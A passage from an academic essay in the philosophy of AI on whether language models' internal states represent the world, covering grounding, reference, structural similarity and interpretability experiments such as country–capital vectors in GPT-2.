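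The state is a good sign of a flood report, and a flood report is a good sign of a flood, but whenever the state is active there was no flood.

This can't happen if the report *screens off* the state from the flood. That means that once we know the passage reports a flood, learning that the state is active does not change the probability that the flood was real. A state that responded equally to true and invented floods would meet this condition. Then

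$$P(A\mid C)\ge 0.9\times0.9=0.81.$$

The figure could be as high as 0.91, depending on how often the state is active when there is no report. Even with screening off, the guaranteed probability falls as the chain gets longer, and ten links at 0.9 guarantee only 0.35. If every link has probability 1, screening off is not needed and the length of the chain does not matter.

Very little text meets the requirement of certainty, since newspapers make mistakes. If we accept less than certainty, we have to ask whether text screens off the model from the world. For a model that learns only from text, the whole text does, but a single claim doesn't, because the model also receives the dateline, the style and the surrounding sentences, which bear on whether the claim is true. A state that responds to flood reports only in fiction therefore indicates a real flood less than 81 per cent of the time,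 while one that responds only to reports from careful news agencies may do so much more often.

Text also differs from smoke in that the word "fire" usually occurs with no fire nearby. People write about the Chicago fire of 1871, fires that never broke out and fires in fiction, so the word is weak evidence that anything is burning near the writer. Talk of absent, past and fictional things damages information about particular events more than information about stable structure. Memphis is as far from Nashville in an old news report as in next year's travel plans, and a novelist who invents a murder in Memphis usually keeps the city on the Mississippi. This doesn't hold where writers invent the whole setting.

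Even a perfect chain of information would not be enough for content, because a state's content can be false. In Dretske's sense, a signal carries the information that a flood happened only if the probability of the flood, given the signal, is 1. In that case the flood did happen, so the information can't be false.

### Indirect causal grounding

In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) argues that language models are connected to the world through the people who wrote their training text. He distinguishes three kinds of *grounding*, the connection that gives words or states their meaning, and thinks each has degrees. Functional grounding comes from a state's role among other states, as the meaning of a chess bishop comes from how it moves. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding comes from causal contact with things.

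Lyre thinks a model trained on text has indirect causal grounding, because the people who wrote the text saw cities and colours, their text mirrors the world, and training extracts *world models*, which he defines as representations structurally similar to parts of the world. His evidence includes the match between models' colour words and human colour space.

Lyre illustrates the idea with Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with a radio, a telephone, and books and newspapers without pictures. Lyre thinks Papageno is in essentially the same position as a language model. Adding pictures, then direct perception, then a body that can move would gradually take him towards direct grounding. Most people would probably agree that Papageno can think about the outside world, but their judgement may rest on something a model lacks, since he has a human brain, hears voices and feels the floor.

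The main difficulty is that Lyre's conditions are too easy to meet. People who knew American geography wrote the newspaper articles that Louwerse and Zwaan used to make their map, so a table of word vectors computed from those articles and stored on a disk would have indirect causal grounding. Lyre could accept this, since he allows degrees of grounding, but then grounding doesn't distinguish a state about Memphis from a record of how people use the word "Memphis".

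Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related objection. A photograph of a cat and a computer-generated image may have the same structure, even though only the photograph comes from a real cat. He concludes that "correspondence is not contact" and that even the photograph does not refer to the cat. The generated image is a good objection to the claim that shared structure is sufficient for representation, but a weaker one against Lyre, who also requires a causal history. Contrary to Cojocariu's conclusion about the photograph, a passport photograph does seem to represent its holder, though perhaps only because officials use it that way.

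### States with a job to do

Information and structure both lack a standard of correctness, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) add in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether a model's states have *intrinsic meaning*, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation, and argue that two conditions matter most.

The first is a causal connection through which the state carries information about the thing, and this connection may run through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it. A language model is one more link in a chain of testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the form of language often reflects the world, as when the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of events.

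The second condition is that the state has the *function* of carrying this information. On the most influential theory, a function comes from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive, which is why hearts still exist. A heart that fails to pump still has this function. In the same way, a state that fails to track a fact can still have the function of tracking it, and it then misrepresents that fact.

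Training a model to predict the next word seems to give its internal states only the function of matching text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière look first to later training. In their example, judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they choose. This training keeps certain internal states because they help the model give true answers, so those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model can still make things up, because a state can fail to perform its function, as a heart can fail to pump blood.

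They argue more cautiously that next-word prediction can sometimes have the same effect. The same situation can be described in a vast number of ways, so it may be more efficient for a model to track the situation than to memorise the sentences. Their best example is the Othello model, whose internal representation of the board affects the moves it predicts. They expect this only in limited domains.

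On this account, a model's states can have content only if they have the right history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers and have the same internal geometry, but its states would have no content because nothing had selected them for any function. Brief further training could begin to give them content.

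The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training made the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that simple animals have meaningful internal states, while a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states. The reply is fair because the question is what a state is for, not how much a training stage improves performance.

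Cojocariu's objection is more serious. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world selects its fly detector directly. A human judge compares a model's answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a score for a piece of text. He says the model's history of selection therefore depends on the judges for its connection to the world.

Suppose the judges share a bias and all believe that Rome is south of Philadelphia. Training then rewards that answer, and the states it retains could have the function of tracking latitude or of tracking what the judges believe about latitude. Both descriptions fit the rewards given when the judges are right, but only the second also fits those given when they are wrong.

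One reply is that pupils also learn about uranium from teachers who make mistakes, and few would say that the pupils' thoughts are about their teachers' opinions. But pupils have other connections to the world. The case that best supports Coelho Mollo and Millière is therefore one in which the judges look up Rome in an atlas, because the judges' beliefs then do not determine which states survive.

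Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where it keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. The model's states depend on text about Earth and don't change when its surroundings do. This would make it a poor guide to Mars, but its states can still be about Earth, just as a map of Earth is still about Earth when someone carries it to Mars. If a state had to change along with its object in order to be about it, people could not think about the past.

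### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer to something its user knows almost nothing about. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to anyone. But when Luke, a student who has just come across the name in one false sentence, texts the same words, he says something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the result. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't connect the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think the history of the name's use in Luke's community connects it to Peano.

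A model trained on the sentence that Luke read also receives a word with that history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that models can't refer because they learn only from form. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the right way. They ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. Even if they are right about the words, it wouldn't follow that the model's internal states represent anything.

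The strongest objection starts from Kripke's requirement that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models lack such intentions. In one example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she mistakes the object there for the animal. It is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, so her intention must have fixed the meaning of "bat". If a model has no intentions, nothing fixes what "bat" means in its output.

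Part of their case is that a model gives "bat" the same vector whether it means the animal or the club, which is true only at the input layer. The harder problem is that having a separate state for the animal doesn't amount to intending to talk about it.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any intention that reference requires must be very slight, because small children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for the intention by ensuring that new uses of a word continue old ones. Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough for reference without such an intention. Lederman and Mahowald treat a model's output as inheriting its meaning from human text. But they point out that models seem able to name things they have just made, such as parts of a drawing, and these names have no earlier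 uses to inherit meaning from.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves her text. A handwritten copy with enough mistakes would not be meaningful. They add that models are not photocopiers, and that most of what they write is new. But novelty alone can't prevent words from inheriting meaning, because Luke can also put "Peano" into a sentence nobody has written before.

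### What has to survive

Suppose a model has a separate vector for each of 50 American cities and uses their names fluently, but the vectors' arrangement doesn't reflect geography. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, the model's word "Memphis" could still refer to Memphis. They allow that reference may require a few ordinary inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but these connect words to other words and don't require an internal map of the world.

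Their view does seem to require that the model distinguish between different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share, to argue against Cappelen and Dever, who think a name in an AI system can refer to the main source of the information associated with it. If a model has one vector for all these people, there may be no main source, or the name may always refer to a famous boxer, even in a letter about someone else's credit score. Context would reduce this problem, as with the two Arlingtons.

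For Coelho Mollo and Millière, representation requires information to survive, but not geometry. A single state whose function is to indicate whether a city is in Tennessee could represent that fact even if the distances between the model's vectors meant nothing. Structure can also carry the information, as it does in the Othello model.

Of the three accounts, only Lyre's makes structure essential, because it requires a world model to be structurally similar to the world. On his account, the scrambled vectors would have no indirect causal grounding in geography, though the model might have some in other subjects. Measurements of distortion and correlation are therefore most directly relevant to his account.

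Structure without history has the opposite weakness. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine English\*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, training would produce the same model, so they conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. The case is harder to construct than it looks, because what people write depends on what their words are about. If "Memphis" meant Seattle and nothing else changed, people would use the word in different sentences. For the statistics to stay the same, speakers of English\* would have to live among things related to each other in the same way as the things around us. Krestnikov's paragraphs with consistently swapped names are a small example of this.

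Two such worlds would produce identical models, and only the histories of their words could determine which world's Memphis each model's "Memphis" referred to. But those histories do not make a model's statements about Memphis true. Luke refers to Peano and is wrong about him. Similarly, "Memphis" in the model with scrambled vectors could refer to the city even if the model contained no information about where it is.

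## How close a correspondence must be, and to what

A name can refer to Memphis even if the speaker knows almost nothing about the city. Accounts that base content on structure also require some match between a model's states and what those states represent. Every match that researchers have measured in a language model is approximate, so these accounts need to specify how poor a match can be before a state no longer represents the thing at all. Even a good match leaves open what the states represent, since the same states may match the world, people's concepts and the statistics of text at once.

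### An outdated map

Suppose a town has six landmarks, which form 15 pairs, and a map printed in 1970 shows a direct road between eight of these pairs. Since then, a flood has cut the road between the market and the harbour, and the council has built one between the school and the airfield. The map is still right about 13 of the 15 pairs. But for roads it is neither an isomorphism nor a homomorphism in either direction, because it shows a road that no longer exists and is missing the new one.

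Chris Swoyer relaxed these requirements in *Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning* (1991), which is about how people learn about one thing by examining a substitute for it. Let $R$ be a relation in the town, $S$ the matching relation on paper and $f$ the map from landmarks to symbols. The map *preserves* $R$ if

$$R(a,b)\Rightarrow S(f(a),f(b)),$$

and it *counter-preserves* $R$ if

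$$S(f(a),f(b))\Rightarrow R(a,b).$$

Swoyer's weaker morphisms may preserve some relations, counter-preserve others and do neither for the rest. A map that omits a new road fails at preservation, and one that still shows a bridge that is gone fails at counter-preservation. A driver whose map omits a road may take a detour. Inferring that a road exists from a line on the map requires counter-preservation, so a driver who relies on the lost bridge will reach the river and be unable to cross there.

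The old map still preserves and counter-preserves "north of" and "on the same bank as", so it is a sound representation of the layout but a flawed one of the roads. In Swoyer's terms, it would fail to represent the town's structure only if no relation survived. This test is too lenient unless we choose the relations beforehand, because we can always define some relation that fits, like the "gap" between the four spoons.

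Philosophers of science such as Newton da Costa and Steven French use *partial structures*, which sort pairs of objects into those that have a relation, those that lack it and those left open. The open group suits science because a physicist may know that gas molecules collide like billiard balls but lack their colour, and not yet know whether some other property carries over. A *partial isomorphism* between two such structures matches each pair with a pair in the same group.

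Suppose the surveyors of 1970 left two pairs open, one of them the school and the airfield. If we also treat those pairs as open in the town, the new road no longer conflicts with the map. The map then specifies 13 pairs, 12 of them correctly. The lost bridge still prevents a match, unless we declare that pair open too. But someone who does this after every error can match the map with any town that has six landmarks, because a map with all 15 pairs open cannot contain an error. Partial isomorphism therefore handles gaps in a map better than it handles errors. We can tell a bad map from an empty one by how many pairs it specifies, provided that we settle which pairs those are before we look for errors.

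In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Robert Cummins separates how accurate a representation is from what it is about. On his view, a representation's structure determines what it depicts, while its *target* is what it is supposed to depict on a given occasion. Accuracy is a matter of degree, but having a target is not. The old map depicts a town with the bridge and without the new road. For a driver today, the target is today's town, so the map is wrong about two pairs. For a historian of the flood, the target is the town of 1970, and the same map has no errors.

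On this account, a bad representation has a target but matches it poorly, while something without a target isn't a representation at all. If a confused tourist uses a map of Lyon to get around Memphis, the map represents Memphis, though terribly. The same map in a drawer in Lyon doesn't represent Memphis at all. The tourist's use makes Memphis the target, however inaccurate the map is. The account therefore depends on what sets the target, and a language model has no user inside it to do what the tourist does.

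### Accuracy that makes a difference

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives the correspondence itself a larger role. It can be approximate, but it must help to explain why a system succeeds at its task. Shea's theory concerns states inside organisms, so the map here stands in for a state of the driver's brain. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers reach their destination with the old map, and that 30 of 100 arrive by luck with a plan of some other town. If small corrections to the old map increase the number who arrive and small added errors reduce it, the map's remaining accuracy explains part of the drivers' success. The plan of the other town explains none of its users' success, although some of its streets will happen to match.

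Because Shea also looks to a system's history, something can still be a representation after it stops being useful. If an earthquake moves every road in a town, a map that guided drivers there for thirty years is still a map of that town the next morning, though all of it is wrong. The plan of the other town doesn't represent this one, even wrongly, because it never guided anyone here.

Explaining success also settles which distortions count as errors. A typical underground railway diagram badly distorts the distances between stations but keeps their order. Passengers use it to count stops and change trains, which depends on the order, so the distorted distances aren't errors. Similarly, the circle of months compresses the distance between opposite months, but this isn't an error if a model uses the circle only to work out which month comes next. A distortion score can't show whether a distortion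 is an error, because it doesn't depend on how the system uses the distances.

A universal threshold, such as a correlation of 0.7, would therefore be arbitrary. In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) ask evaluators to declare the context, the kind of meaning, the expected disturbances and the tolerance in advance, then report several scores instead of one verdict. In their example, a robot in a particular kitchen hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". A typo or a change in the lighting should shift its interpretation only slightly. A single accuracy score would not show that a system picks the right mug in normal light but fails when the light is dimmed.

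Yildirim and Paul (2023) likewise argue in *From task structures to world models* that coarse knowledge of the world is good enough for most tasks, and that detailed knowledge takes more computation than its benefits justify. They still find the match between language models and colour space "underwhelming", with a correlation of about 0.2 in the study by Abdou and colleagues. Colour has a simple three-dimensional structure, and people write about it a great deal. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation. On Shea's account, this weak match is a reason to doubt that the model's colour geometry is much use for fine comparisons, but the geometry might be enough for telling reds from blues.

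Isaac draws on logic for a different reason why requiring an exact match is too strict. Two models of possible worlds can make exactly the same sentences true in a modal logic (a logic of possibility and necessity) even if one contains more worlds than the other. The models are the same in the respect that matters to the logician, but they are not isomorphic. Isaac recommends separating the mathematical standard for a match from the standard for calling something a representation.

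### Why the best match does not settle the target

How closely a state matches something may suggest what the state represents, but doesn't necessarily settle it. For example, if a model's distances correlate with a text statistic at 0.95 and with real distances at 0.6, they may be about the text.

Under this rule, no representation could be mistaken. The old map matches the town of 1970 better than today's town, so it would count as a correct map of the town in 1970 rather than a mistaken map of the town today. Someone who believes that San Diego is west of Reno would have a correct belief about some other arrangement of cities. A state can misrepresent its target only if something other than the best match determines what the target is.

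Williams reaches a related conclusion by asking what could explain a match between a model's states and the world. He considers luck, as with the frog and the asteroids, and also the possibility that a match with colours is a by-product of a match with how people use colour words. The match with colours would then be reliable and would hold for new models trained on new text. Shuffling the labels, the usual check against chance, would show that the match is not accidental, but not that the model uses it. The model would not need to memorise its training text for this explanation to hold, only to capture the relations among some important words.

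Williams's emphasis has shifted towards this rival. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, Williams says the main challenge is that models deal only with text. In the abstract of the version published in *Mind & Language* in 2026, Williams adds that a claim about real-world content requires "carefully eliminating alternative, more deflationary, content assignments". Both versions conclude that models trained on text may represent the world, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

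The structure a language model learns could also correspond to human concepts, rather than to the world or the statistics of text. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue, much as Taniguchi and colleagues do, that a learner with enough text can recover much of people's shared conceptual structure. They also call the result a compressed model of the world, which is fair where human concepts follow the world closely. But people see violet as similar to red, though the two are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, and a model that recovers this similarity matches human perception rather than physics.

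Some philosophers ask what a whole language model represents, rather than what its internal states represent. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, treat language models as scientific models of certain aspects of human language. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, denies that they directly represent either the structure of natural languages or the world, and thinks they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct. Both views are compatible with a language model having internal states that represent cities. Similarly, a weather model represents the whole atmosphere, and one of its variables represents the humidity over Memphis.

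### Sensitivity to internal relations

If the best match can't determine what a state represents, the way the system uses the match might determine it. Williams, who draws heavily on Shea, sets two conditions for use. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

Place cells are neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly. In several models of route planning, the brain runs this network while the rat is not moving and finds the shortest path through it. The planned route therefore depends on the connections between the cells, which must match the layout of the rat's surroundings for it to reach its destination.

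Without the sensitivity condition, any feature that a researcher can measure might count as a representation. Isaac contrasts a map, whose key lists the marks that matter, with an oil painting, which has no key. The paint is thicker in some places than in others, and this relief may match a landscape somewhere. Shea's example is a brain whose neurons differ slightly in colour. Even if these differences matched some relation in the world, they would not represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron.

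A language model has no key either, and it may not be sensitive to many of the relations that researchers measure in it, just as with the hue of neurons. Representational similarity analysis compares whole activity vectors, but the later parts of the network may never do so. An attention head, one of the units that combine information from different words, converts vectors into shorter ones before comparing them. If the conversion discards the directions that encode geography, the head is not sensitive to the geographical distances that the researcher found.

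But an attention head does compare vectors with one another, so some relations between vectors affect processing. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that the distances an attention head computes can carry content. He contrasts them with some schemes for splitting text into pieces, which he calls "purely nominal". The number that identifies "Memphis" in a model's vocabulary may be close to the number for "carrot" without any consequence.

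A network's sensitivity to one relation between vectors is no evidence that it is sensitive to another, so researchers have to check each relation separately. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which adding the same vector often changed a model's output from a country to its capital, and takes this as a sign that the difference between two vectors can matter to the network. That wouldn't show that the network responds to distance in general, or to whether one region of the space lies inside another.

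### Success that depends on the match

A system could be sensitive to an internal relation without benefiting from that relation's match with a particular thing. Processing in the frog's brain may well depend on the distances among its patterns of activity. But if those distances match the distances among a group of asteroids, the match doesn't help the frog catch flies, since it would catch just as many if the asteroids moved.

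Williams quotes a summary by Lee and Calder, according to which success must depend on the *degree* of similarity between the internal structure and its object. It is therefore not enough for the system to succeed and for a match to exist. Success should also increase as the match improves, other things being equal.

Yildirim and Paul define a world model partly by the behaviour it supports. In their published version, as quoted by Williams, a world model must enable "accurate planning and high-reward actions back in the real world". They also distinguish *instrumental knowledge*, the ability to do a range of tasks well, from *worldly knowledge*, which uses an internal model of the things in question. A translation program that works from how phrases in two languages correspond may have a lot of instrumental knowledge but hardly any worldly knowledge.

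They illustrate the difference with two questions to GPT-4. Asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. With "sphere" and "cube" in place of "ball" and "box", it chose the wrong arrangement in eight of ten attempts. The physics is the same in both questions, so a system that relied on a model of objects and forces should give the same answer to both, while one that compared how plausible the phrases sound could easily give different answers. A single pair of questions to a model from 2023 doesn't establish much about language models in general, but changing the words while keeping the physical situation fixed is a good method.

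Taken literally, the demand for actions in the real world would exclude every model that only produces text. Excluding them for that reason alone seems too strict. A traveller who follows a model's directions and arrives has acted successfully in the world, and the accuracy of the directions helps explain the arrival. A more serious gap is that the model usually gets no feedback about the outcome. Unless the traveller's success affects later training, it can't explain why the model has the states it has.

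### Poland moves its capital

Whether a language model succeeds depends on how its task is described. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does the model, because nobody has retrained it. The model now fails if its task is to name capitals, but it succeeds if its task is to produce the most probable next word, since what people write has hardly changed.

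The answer and the internal states are the same in both descriptions. On the first, the states that link Poland with Warsaw misrepresent Poland, while on the second they may correctly represent how people use the two names. No measurement of the model at that moment could show which description is right, so Williams looks to the past.

Shea takes the standard of success from a history of selection, like the one that gives hearts the function of pumping blood. Frogs snap at small black things in the air because many of those things were flies in the past, so catching a speck of soot instead of a fly is a failure. He lists three processes that can set such a standard: natural selection, a behaviour's contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback.

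For a language model, the relevant process is training, and Williams reaches a conclusion similar to Coelho Mollo and Millière's. Next-word prediction, or *pre-training*, gives a model the task of producing probable text, because the algorithm rewards a falsehood whenever the training text continues with one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which uses people's choices between answers to train the model further, can give it the task of answering truthfully, and "Warsaw" would then be a mistake.

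This describes the task of the whole system, but a part of it may work differently. Williams imagines a pre-trained model that has to continue a text by someone with poor geography. The model might first retrieve a country's true capital and then adjust its answer to what such a person would write. The final answer would be false but probable, and one step towards it would rely on a match with the world. Another model might get the same answer directly from associations between names, and pre-training is compatible with either process.

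### Facts, beliefs and wording

The contrast between the two kinds of training leaves out the third candidate, human beliefs. Raters who hadn't heard about the move would prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków", so their feedback would strengthen the outdated answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes more generally that pre-trained states represent co-occurrence statistics, and that human feedback redirects them towards human beliefs instead of the world.

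The Polish case can't separate beliefs from wording, because both favour "Warsaw", but other cases can. The banana example in the table is the invented one from the discussion of reporting bias, in which writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. The last row is based on Barbara Tversky's finding that most participants placed Rome south of Philadelphia, and on the assumption that texts which state Rome's latitude usually copy it from a reference work.

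| Question | Usual wording in text | What most people believe | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Poland soon after the move | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kraków |
| Usual colour of a banana | green | yellow | yellow |
| Latitude of Rome | about 42° N | below 40° N | about 42° N |

A model whose task is to match human beliefs should call bananas yellow and place Rome too far south. One that follows the usual wording should call bananas green and give Rome's latitude correctly. One whose task is to state the truth should get both right, and its failure over Poland would count as a mistake, though one it could not have avoided.

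The argument of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is weaker when raters look up facts, like the judges who consult an atlas about Rome. Its strength therefore depends on how a developer collected its ratings, and even on the subject, since raters are more likely to check a dose of medicine than the direction from one city to another. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) take a much more favourable view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that language models satisfy key conditions of all the main theories of representation, including those based on structure and those based on selection.

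According to the same paper that describes a model's task as matching beliefs, a system can understand things without representing the world directly. This is plausible for much everyday competence, because where most people are right, a model that tracks their beliefs gives the same answers as one that tracks the facts.

### Why imperfect text helps

If text mirrored the world perfectly, nobody could tell a model that represents the world from one that represents text. Suppose the city people mention most often with each country were always its capital. A list of capitals would then be identical to a list of most-mentioned cities. Any change that brought the model's states closer to one list would bring them equally close to the other, and success would depend equally on both matches.

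The partial correlation between model and world is also undefined when text and world correlate perfectly, because its formula gives zero divided by zero. Just below a perfect correlation it is defined, but little evidence bears on it. At a correlation of 0.98, only 4 per cent of the variation in the world's structure is independent of the text statistic, compared with 19 per cent at 0.9 and 75 per cent at 0.5.

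Williams suggests that in real text "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Such differences make it possible, at least in principle, to alter a model's geometry in favour of one list or the other and see which change helps the model more.

The differences can provide evidence about a model only if it could have learned the truth from some other part of the text. Encyclopedias state that Canberra is Australia's capital, even if Sydney comes up more often, so a model that links Australia with Canberra has learned more than how often each name appears. In the Kraków case, no text contains the answer before the news gets out, and a model trained on text will answer "Warsaw" whatever its states represent. That case can only clarify what the rival descriptions mean.

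The differences can also show only so much, because each comparison uses one text statistic. If a model departs from that statistic and agrees with the world, a critic can propose a richer one, such as how often a city follows the words "the capital of". Each richer statistic is likely to be closer to the truth and so harder to tell apart from it. Eventually the statistic is so complicated, and fits the capitals so exactly, that it is simpler to suppose the model uses the capitals. But that is a judgement about which explanation is better, which correlations alone cannot settle.

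### Who sets the standard of success

A critic may object that people supply all these standards. Engineers choose what to reward, raters judge the answers, and the string "Warsaw" names a city only for readers who know the word. The model's success would then be like that of a calculator, which adds correctly only because we read its display as numbers.

According to Williams, Jacqueline Harding accepts part of this and is content to stipulate the task, then ask whether a model's states help the model perform it. This suits an engineer who wants to know whether a model can name capitals. But it can't determine what the states represent independently of the engineer's choice of task. If a colleague stipulated next-word prediction instead, the same answer, "Warsaw", could count as a success rather than an error.

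Williams appeals to training to avoid this dependence. People's purposes explain why a training process rewarded certain answers, but later readers can't alter what it rewarded. The same is true of breeding. Shepherds had their own reasons for choosing which dogs to breed, but it is now a fact about sheepdogs that their ancestors had puppies because they herded sheep. Someone who decides to regard a sheepdog as a guard dog doesn't change that history. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the same point about training when they call the meaning of such states intrinsic.

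Quigley and Maynard argue that an evaluator's list of intended meanings determines which answers count as correct in a test but does not give the system any meanings. For the system to have meanings, the relevant mechanisms must be inside it and, on their stronger requirement, it must have acquired them by learning or evolution. Quigley and Maynard are stricter than Williams about what existing training achieves. They judge that language models do well on linguistic tasks but have not been selected for success on tasks in the world, which would require interacting with it.

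Cojocariu extends the objection by claiming that the whole framework of representation judges accuracy in language. If so, checking a model's states against the world would only compare one description with another. The claim is wrong about animals, because a rat that takes the wrong turn goes hungry even if nobody describes it. It is closer to the truth for a model that produces only text, because a rater who checks an answer in an atlas is still comparing text with text.

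Even then, the atlas is not just more text of the same kind, because surveyors measured its latitudes and a wrong figure would have sent ships off course. Feedback can also bypass readers entirely. If training rewards a model when a program it has written runs and produces the right output, the reward depends on what the computer does, and a faulty program goes unrewarded even if every programmer who read it thought it was correct. Such training could give a model's states the task of tracking what programs do, but not the task of tracking where Memphis is. On a view that ties content to training, one model could therefore represent the world in one subject and only people's descriptions of it in another.

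## Experiments that alter a model's internal structure

Training may give a model's states the function of tracking the world, people's beliefs or the wording of text, but we can't tell from the training which structure the finished model relies on. Probes and similarity scores can't show this either, because they measure what a researcher can extract from the states, which may differ from what the model's later layers use.

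A language model can represent the order of the calendar without being able to calculate with it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the internal states for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months. But when they tested GPT-2 on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 of 49 right, while guessing among the seven days would get about 7. With months it got 10 of 144 right, while guessing would get 12.

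To find out whether a model uses a structure, researchers change that structure and observe the output. Suppose a model answers "Wednesday" when asked which day comes two days after Monday. If researchers replace part of its internal state for "Monday" with the matching part for "Friday" and the answer changes to "Sunday", the later layers use that part.

A successful swap doesn't show that the later layers use relations between states. They might treat the vectors for the seven days as arbitrary labels, in which case the swap would work just as well if the days were in a scrambled order. Testing for sensitivity to relations requires changing a relation, for instance by adding the same difference to many vectors or by moving a state part of the way towards its neighbour. It also requires a control, such as a random shift of the same size, because a large enough change can disrupt a network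 whatever the state represents.

### Shifting the geometry two ways

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on the world's structure or the text's. The experimenter adjusts a layer's geometry to match the world more closely, separately adjusts it to match a text statistic more closely, and compares the effects on the model's success. Improving the match that the model relies on should help more than improving the other, and weakening it should do more harm.

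The test needs cases in which world and text disagree, such as the two that Williams suggests, Australia and Nigeria. These are conjectures and not counts, so an experimenter would first have to check that writers really mention Sydney and Lagos with their countries more often than the capitals, Canberra and Abuja. If they do, and some layer links each country to a city, the two hypotheses make these predictions:

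| Change to the layer | If the model relies on capitals | If the model relies on the most-mentioned cities |
|---|---|---|
| Move the links towards Canberra and Abuja | Success rises | Success falls or stays the same |
| Move the links towards Sydney and Lagos | Success falls or stays the same | Success rises |
| Weaken only the match with capitals | Large loss | Little or no loss |
| Weaken only the match with most-mentioned cities | Little or no loss | Large loss |

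The last two rows matter when a layer already matches one of the structures so well that it has little room to improve.

As in the case of Poland's capital, the model's training determines what counts as success. Success means producing probable words for a model trained only to predict text, but giving true answers for a model trained with human feedback to be truthful. The same shift could therefore count as a benefit in one model and as harm in another.

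A model that relies on capitals may do so in only a few layers, so a negative result in one layer is weak evidence. A shift close to the output can also insert the answer directly. If the last layers only turn the link into a word, moving the link to Canberra makes the model print "Canberra" whatever it relied on before. Asking questions whose answer is not a city would help. One could ask whether the capital has a seaport, since Sydney and Lagos are on the coast while Canberra and Abuja are inland.

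### One vector for many capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, altered the link between countries and capitals in GPT2-Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 with 24 layers. They gave the model France and Paris as an example, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They decoded its prediction at each layer and found that it was still "Poland" at layer 18 but became "Warsaw" at layer 19, where one component added a vector to the model's state.

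They saved this vector and inserted it in layers 18 to 23 while the model read strings of unrelated words. One string repeated "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". Nothing in the string prompted the model to name a capital, and without the vector it would have continued with "China".

With the vector, the typical rank of the correct capital among possible next words improved from about 10th to about 3rd, and the capital came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent, the vector had no real effect, and the model usually still predicted the country. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT2-Medium had never firmly linked some rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. They also found the vector worked less well for some names because of how the model splits them into pieces. The effect on capitals was positive but weaker in the larger model GPT-J.

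A difference taken from the vectors for Poland and Warsaw turns China into Beijing, which should not happen if the vectors for countries and capitals were arbitrary labels. This is evidence that the model is sensitive to the relation between a country and its capital. It doesn't show that the model itself compares two vectors to find their difference, an idea Williams treats as a speculative extension of the result.

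The experiment did not compare capitals with a rival structure, such as largest cities, and most countries would be unsuitable for that comparison because their capital is also their largest city. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) has the same limitation. In that paper, adding a country–capital vector to GPT-J produced "Ulaanbaatar" after a sentence about visiting Mongolia and "Bangkok" after one about travelling to Thailand. Both cities are also the largest in their countries and probably the most mentioned, so the vector could have encoded "main city" instead of "capital".

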